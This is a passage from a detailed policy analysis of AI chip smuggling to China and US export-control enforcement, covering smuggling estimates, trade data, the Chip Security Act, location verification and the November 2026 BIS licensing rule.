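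Grunewald also cites a much larger allegation. Two unnamed people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would exceed the paper's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024, but the allegation rests on those two sources, and it is unclear how many of the chips were among Megaspeed's purchases.

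If these accusations hold up, they point to a flaw in the 2025 model. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20 percent chance that cloud-computing fronts were smuggling on a large scale alongside the shell companies. Megaspeed and the Singapore company Aperia were both official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Prosecutors accuse Aperia's chief executive of running a smuggling operation, and he has pleaded not guilty. Much of the Megaspeed and Super Micro evidence concerns 2025, but the alleged deception in the Singapore case began in November 2023. If fronts were already moving tens of thousands of chips in 2024, the 20 percent estimate was too low.

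### Trade records

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on vendors or indictments. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than exporters do from Malaysian customs.

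The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 64,000 chips at $50,000 each, the price in the two big 2024 deals, or about 128,000 at the $25,000 that Epoch AI's list implies for the Aperia servers. Either number would be compatible with a total of 140,000 in 2024, since Malaysia is only one route. But two countries' trade records often differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third port, and a server doesn't necessarily contain a controlled chip. More of the gap may also date from 2025. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion worth of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of that year, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist.

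C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, looked for individual transactions instead. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions, most with ties to the government and the defence industry, had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents, so they are good evidence of routes and buyers but provide almost no evidence of scale.

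The highest rival estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. The Super Micro servers held about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's count and needed more than 100 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts at that rate could mean as many as 1.2 million chips. Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025 is 466,000. The SemiAnalysis figure dates from late 2026 and may include another year of smuggling, so it is weak evidence about 2024.

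### Whether smuggling defeats the controls

Grunewald and Fist think that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls, and they see this as a reason to enforce them. In their view, the problem is recent, the government has done little about it, and chip companies lack the defence industry's experience in exporting sensitive goods. The amount of smuggling under weak enforcement therefore doesn't show how much there would be under strong enforcement. They calculate that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS spends $55 million a year on enforcement. They also argue that several of the 2024 cases could each have brought penalties of over $200 million, so enforcement would probably pay for itself. This holds only if BIS can find someone with money to fine, such as a distributor or server maker, since a shell company can disappear.

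The controls still seem to constrain China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and about a third of China's. If both figures are right, China has only about 9 percent of the world's capacity, including smuggled chips. Before the first controls in 2022, China accounted for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Economist. The comparison is loose because revenue doesn't measure capacity and American companies have since spent enormous sums on chips. But Chinese companies that pay a premium for smuggled chips would presumably buy more chips if they could get them at the normal price.

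Huang has argued that China already has enough computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he said on a podcast that AI is a parallel computing problem, so China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. ChinaTalk responds that total computing power is only part of what matters. It estimates China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply. The higher total would reduce the smuggled share from a third to about a quarter.

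The opposing view rests on more than smuggling. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls on their own "will largely fail" to slow Chinese AI, though it accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Its reasons include leaky enforcement, better algorithms that let developers get more out of each chip, and the growing importance of putting AI to wide use over building the best model first. It recommends keeping export controls and adding other measures, such as checks on who uses powerful AI systems through the cloud.

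Its main example is DeepSeek, which built competitive models far more cheaply than its American rivals. But DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on legally bought H800s, which were only somewhat less capable than the banned chips. The example therefore shows how much a good lab can do with a limited number of strong chips, but not how it would manage without them. American labs can also use more efficient algorithms, and they have more chips to run them on. Chatham House's point about wide use is harder to answer, because many useful applications don't need a frontier model.

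Others doubt that enforcement could ever be tight enough. The Economist argued that smugglers would keep finding loopholes and that America would do better to innovate faster. It quoted a server company executive who called verifying every end user "practically impossible". *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, notes that companies make millions of chips, which are small and easy to conceal, unlike the heavy machines used to manufacture them. Another CSIS paper, *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, finds that evasion is likely more common than people suspect but still proposes ways to secure the supply chain, starting with certifying distributors.

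The recent cases suggest that smugglers depend more on false paperwork than on concealment. A hundred thousand H100s in eight-chip servers weigh about 1,500 tonnes, and someone has to order, finance and house them. McGuire's account for the Council on Foreign Relations describes visible warning signs about one buyer, Megaspeed. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore entity took ownership of it. About three weeks before the certification, the United States had barred unlicensed sales to any company headquartered in China. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. These facts were enough to raise questions about the buyer without inspecting every server in Asia. McGuire calls the affair a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and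 blames the practice of leaving enforcement to private companies.

Smuggling is also only one way Chinese companies get restricted chips. In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. That share can't be compared directly with the 2025 paper's 10 percent, which covers only smuggled chips and only the training capacity added in 2024. Remote access was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, and Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others on that basis. Even perfect enforcement against smugglers would have left this route open until new US rules restricted large-scale rentals in November 2026.

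## The recommendations and what became of them

Fist and Grunewald made four recommendations in 2023 and six in 2025. Most of them address one weakness, which is that BIS doesn't know where controlled chips are supposed to be and so can't tell when some go missing. By December 2026 the government had gone further than either paper on licensing and had given BIS part of the money, and Congress was close to requiring location checks. But nobody had built the general record of chip ownership that both papers called for.

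### The 2023 proposals

In their 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald favoured measures that would cost the government little, still work as the number of chips grew, and catch smuggling to any country. Their main proposal was a chip registry. Exporters would supply the data under licences that BIS would normally approve, and owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. BIS would inspect a random sample of the chips.

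They also proposed a licence or reporting requirement for large exports, aimed at the cloud-computing front companies they had forecast. Exporters would have to screen the buyers, for example by visiting their data centres, and forbid them by contract to resell chips without a BIS licence. A buyer that passed the review could then buy as many chips as it wanted.

Third, Fist and Grunewald proposed that nine governments, mostly in Southeast Asia but including India, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, check buyers themselves. BIS could train their officers, and the United States could offer something in return through a trade agreement. Finally, they asked Congress to give BIS about $57 million more for fiscal year 2025. Of this, $45 million would modernise enforcement along lines CSIS had recommended, and the rest would pay for the registry and inspections.

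### How many chips BIS would have to inspect

The inspections were meant to reveal large losses without tracking down every smuggled chip. Suppose that N chips are missing from a stock of S. A randomly chosen chip is then in its proper place with probability 1 − N/S, and n inspections in a row find nothing wrong with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To have a probability p of finding at least one missing chip, BIS needs

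n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

Fist and Grunewald estimated that there were a million exported controlled chips and set out to detect the loss of 10,000. A 90% chance of detecting such a loss requires ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229, inspections. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. If the stock grew to 10 million, BIS would need about ten times as many inspections to detect the same loss.

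The "90 percent confidence" is the chance that the inspections would find a missing chip if 10,000 were missing. The chance that fewer than 10,000 are missing after a clean round, in which inspectors find no missing chips, is different because it also depends on how likely smuggling seemed beforehand. Suppose that either 10,000 chips are missing or none are. A clean round would lower a 50 percent probability of smuggling to 9 percent, but a 90 percent probability only to 47 percent.

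Smaller losses are easier to miss. If 1,000 chips were missing, one round of inspections would have only a 20 percent chance of finding any of them, though four rounds over two years would raise that to 60 percent. If the 2025 paper's median estimate of 140,000 were missing, about 160 inspections would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, even in a stock of 10 million.

All of this assumes that the registry is complete, that BIS picks chips at random, and that inspectors always notice a missing chip. Smugglers could make the registry incomplete by falsely reporting chips as destroyed. Fist and Grunewald also suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, which shell companies could exploit by splitting their orders.

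The third assumption is the most doubtful. To save money, Fist and Grunewald suggested letting owners post the selected chip to a US trade office, with a deadline too short to fetch it from China. But a courier can carry a single chip from Hong Kong to Singapore within a day. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later concluded that mail-in inspections weren't secure enough, as one of them explains in an interview with Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). Visits to data centres would be more reliable, but 460 visits would equal nearly half of all the end-use checks BIS made in 2021.

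The programme would cost about $10.9 million a year. Nearly all of this is fixed: $9.9 million for 33 staff, $800,000 for replacement chips and $120,000 for equipment. At $200 each, 500 inspections would add $100,000. Fist and Grunewald included enough staff for 30,000 inspections a year, so at first each inspection would cost about $22,000 in total. They thought BIS could run a pilot for under $1 million by using some of its existing checks.

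Fist and Grunewald argued that inspections would add little to the chip replacements data centre operators already make, though operators might object to pulling out working chips. They wrote that about 5 percent of chips probably fail each year, so operators already replace about 100 of every 2,000, and an inspection would add one more.

### From a registry to a notification rule

By 2025 Grunewald and Fist had given up on random inspections, calling manual, one-off checks insufficient because smugglers could easily fool them. In the $120 million order that The Information described, the broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the chips there for a while in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them.

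| 2025 proposal | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Stricter due diligence by chip companies and distributors | Sellers know little about who ends up with their chips |
| Notification of large transfers | BIS loses track of chips after the first sale |
| Location verification | Inspections are slow and easy to fool |
| More help from intelligence agencies | BIS can't map smuggling networks on its own |
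| Whistleblower rewards and private lawsuits | Insiders have little reason to report violations |
| A BIS budget of $313 million | BIS has too few staff and outdated tools |

The notification rule was a reduced version of the registry. Grunewald and Fist designed it so that BIS could introduce it without new money or legal powers, and they drafted the text, modelling it on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items within three months, with a foreign company or location involved, would have to report each item's serial number, new owner and new location to BIS by the end of the following month. BIS could then notice, for example, that a company had received 400 chips, reported no resale, and couldn't show where they were.

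Many small smugglers would fall below the reporting threshold. In Grunewald and Aird's forecast, a typical shell company bought 100 chips a year, or about 25 every three months, so neither its purchases nor its shipments to China would have to be reported. A smuggler above the threshold could also lie. Grunewald and Fist relied on penalties to prevent this, including loss of access to Nvidia's distributors, but that penalty would hardly deter a disposable shell company.

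By December 2026, the closest BIS had come to a notification rule was a reporting condition for some exports to five countries, described below. After Huang's testimony, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that investigators still needed to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips had gone to which data centres. A working registry would have let BIS look up much of this.

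### Location verification

Software can automate part of what the inspectors would have done. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out China. The chip also has to prove its identity, or a smuggler could leave another computer in Singapore to reply in its place.

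A slow reply proves little about a chip's location because busy networks also cause delays. The method is also harder to use near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to be sure the chip was outside China.

Grunewald and Fist wanted chip companies to add location verification to controlled chips through a firmware update, and they suggested that BIS could make regular checks a condition of importing chips. They expected it to cost less than inspections. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by IAPS, where Grunewald works, also calls a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap, and recommends combining it with a chip registry.

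The CSET study provides outside support for this. According to Tavenner's interview, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals passed. They then modelled more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. This is strong evidence on relative cost, although it comes from simulations rather than a trial on real data centres. Feldgoise also said that timed signals had "serious limitations", that inspections were still useful for following up on leads, and that nobody could know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

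Location verification is limited because a smuggler can disconnect the chip. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, but it may also have broken. At the 5 percent failure rate that Fist and Grunewald assumed in 2023, about 50,000 chips in a stock of a million would break and stop responding every year. BIS would need good ownership records and some inspections to tell these from smuggled chips, so location verification can't fully replace the registry.

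Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is true, but it concerns remote access. Location verification is meant to detect chips that have physically moved, and occasional checks are enough for that. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions. They can't, because someone has to investigate when a chip stops responding to checks.

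Nvidia objects on security and privacy grounds, saying it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill to require location checks, replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a block on using chips in certain places. Grunewald and Fist add that the method reveals only a chip's rough location and gives the chip company no other data. These replies answer the charge that the government would control the chips, but any new firmware can still contain mistakes that hackers could exploit.

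Nvidia appears less doubtful that the checks would work. In November 2026, Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025, weeks before the second CNAS paper appeared. The original version would have required location verification within six months.

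The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be location software or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so smugglers could move evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound, and Fist and Grunewald built their 2023 proposal around random selection and short notice for the same reason. If the Commerce Department settled for scheduled audits, the law would add little to checks that smugglers have already gotten past.

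In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Two of them are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chip-making equipment. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the move a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the two countries. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, report that by October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another version.

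On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this a significant endorsement. Two days later McGuire wrote that Congress was likely to pass three export control measures, presumably the same ones, by the end of the year. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to becoming law, but its requirements could still change in the final text.

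In his written testimony of 3 December, Huang said Nvidia had developed and deployed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He didn't say how many chips run it or whether buyers have to use it. The second omission matters more because smugglers won't choose to be tracked.

Huang also announced a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. These changes partly provide the due diligence that Grunewald and Fist recommended. Grunewald and Fist also wanted Nvidia to make its distributors follow the same standards. The Megaspeed affair shows why, since McGuire notes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

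### The November 2026 licensing rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This was the biggest change in policy, and it was not among the ten recommendations. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the five countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

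In 2025, Grunewald and Fist mentioned that BIS could extend the chip ban to countries that smugglers often use, but didn't recommend it. The rule resembles the 2023 proposal for licences on large exports, except that it depends mainly on the destination rather than the size of the order. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and doesn't mention either CNAS paper.

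The rule removes smugglers' easiest route, which was to buy chips without a licence through a new company in Singapore or Malaysia. They could still apply for a licence under false pretences or move to other countries. The five countries don't include India, the Philippines or Taiwan, all of which Grunewald and Aird had listed as likely transit points, although the Commerce Department can add more. McGuire also points out that the controls don't stop sales within the United States to Chinese companies' American affiliates.

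The rule also restricts remote access, which neither paper recommended. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing capacity than the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that already exceed that limit have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

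BIS now also requires data centres and chip exporters to vet their customers thoroughly, including who owns them. Earlier in 2026 it had attached similar conditions to some legal chip sales to China. A rule in the Federal Register requires the Chinese recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The due diligence that Grunewald and Fist had asked companies to adopt voluntarily is therefore now partly compulsory.

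In their 2023 paper, Fist and Grunewald proposed rewarding countries for checking buyers, but BIS now threatens import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade ministry had already begun requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips in July 2025. Singapore's government said it was studying the details of the November rule, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

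### Informants, intelligence and money

Employees of distributors and server makers may notice a suspicious order long before BIS does. Grunewald and Fist proposed paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Someone whose tip led to a $200 million fine would receive $20 million to $60 million. They wanted foreigners to qualify, since most violations happen abroad, and suggested a $1 million minimum for violations so that trivial reports would not overwhelm BIS.

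Fist and Grunewald also proposed letting private citizens sue export control violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. The False Claims Act already allows this for fraud against the government. In fiscal year 2022, such suits made up about 70 percent of cases under that law and brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered. But those defendants did business with the US government. Suits over exports would mainly threaten established companies, since shell companies have little money to collect.

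Senator Mike Rounds and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill for a whistleblower programme in April 2025, before the paper appeared. Their bill isn't among the three measures that lawmakers moved to add to the defence bill in July 2026. Unless Congress passes it some other way before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Grunewald and Fist recommended making export enforcement a top priority for the spy agencies and creating a joint team with BIS to map smuggling networks and pass leads to companies. The only public clue about whether companies get such leads is testimony from Nvidia's Huang that the government had never given him a defensive intelligence briefing about Alice Huang. Officials may have had good reasons to keep their suspicions about her from him, and others at Nvidia may have known more.

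Congress has provided some of the money. It didn't grant the extra $57 million that Fist and Grunewald had sought for 2025, and BIS's budget that year was $191 million. They then backed the White House's request for $313 million in fiscal year 2026, an increase of 64 percent. Congress approved about $235 million, which gave BIS a little over a third of the requested increase.

Grunewald and Fist had argued that the full increase would pay for itself if it led to fines covering just 2,100 smuggled H100s a year. That works out at about $58,000 per chip, which is plausible given that BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei. But fines go to the federal government rather than to BIS, so successful enforcement doesn't increase the agency's budget. Since the November rule, BIS has also had to review licence applications from five more countries.
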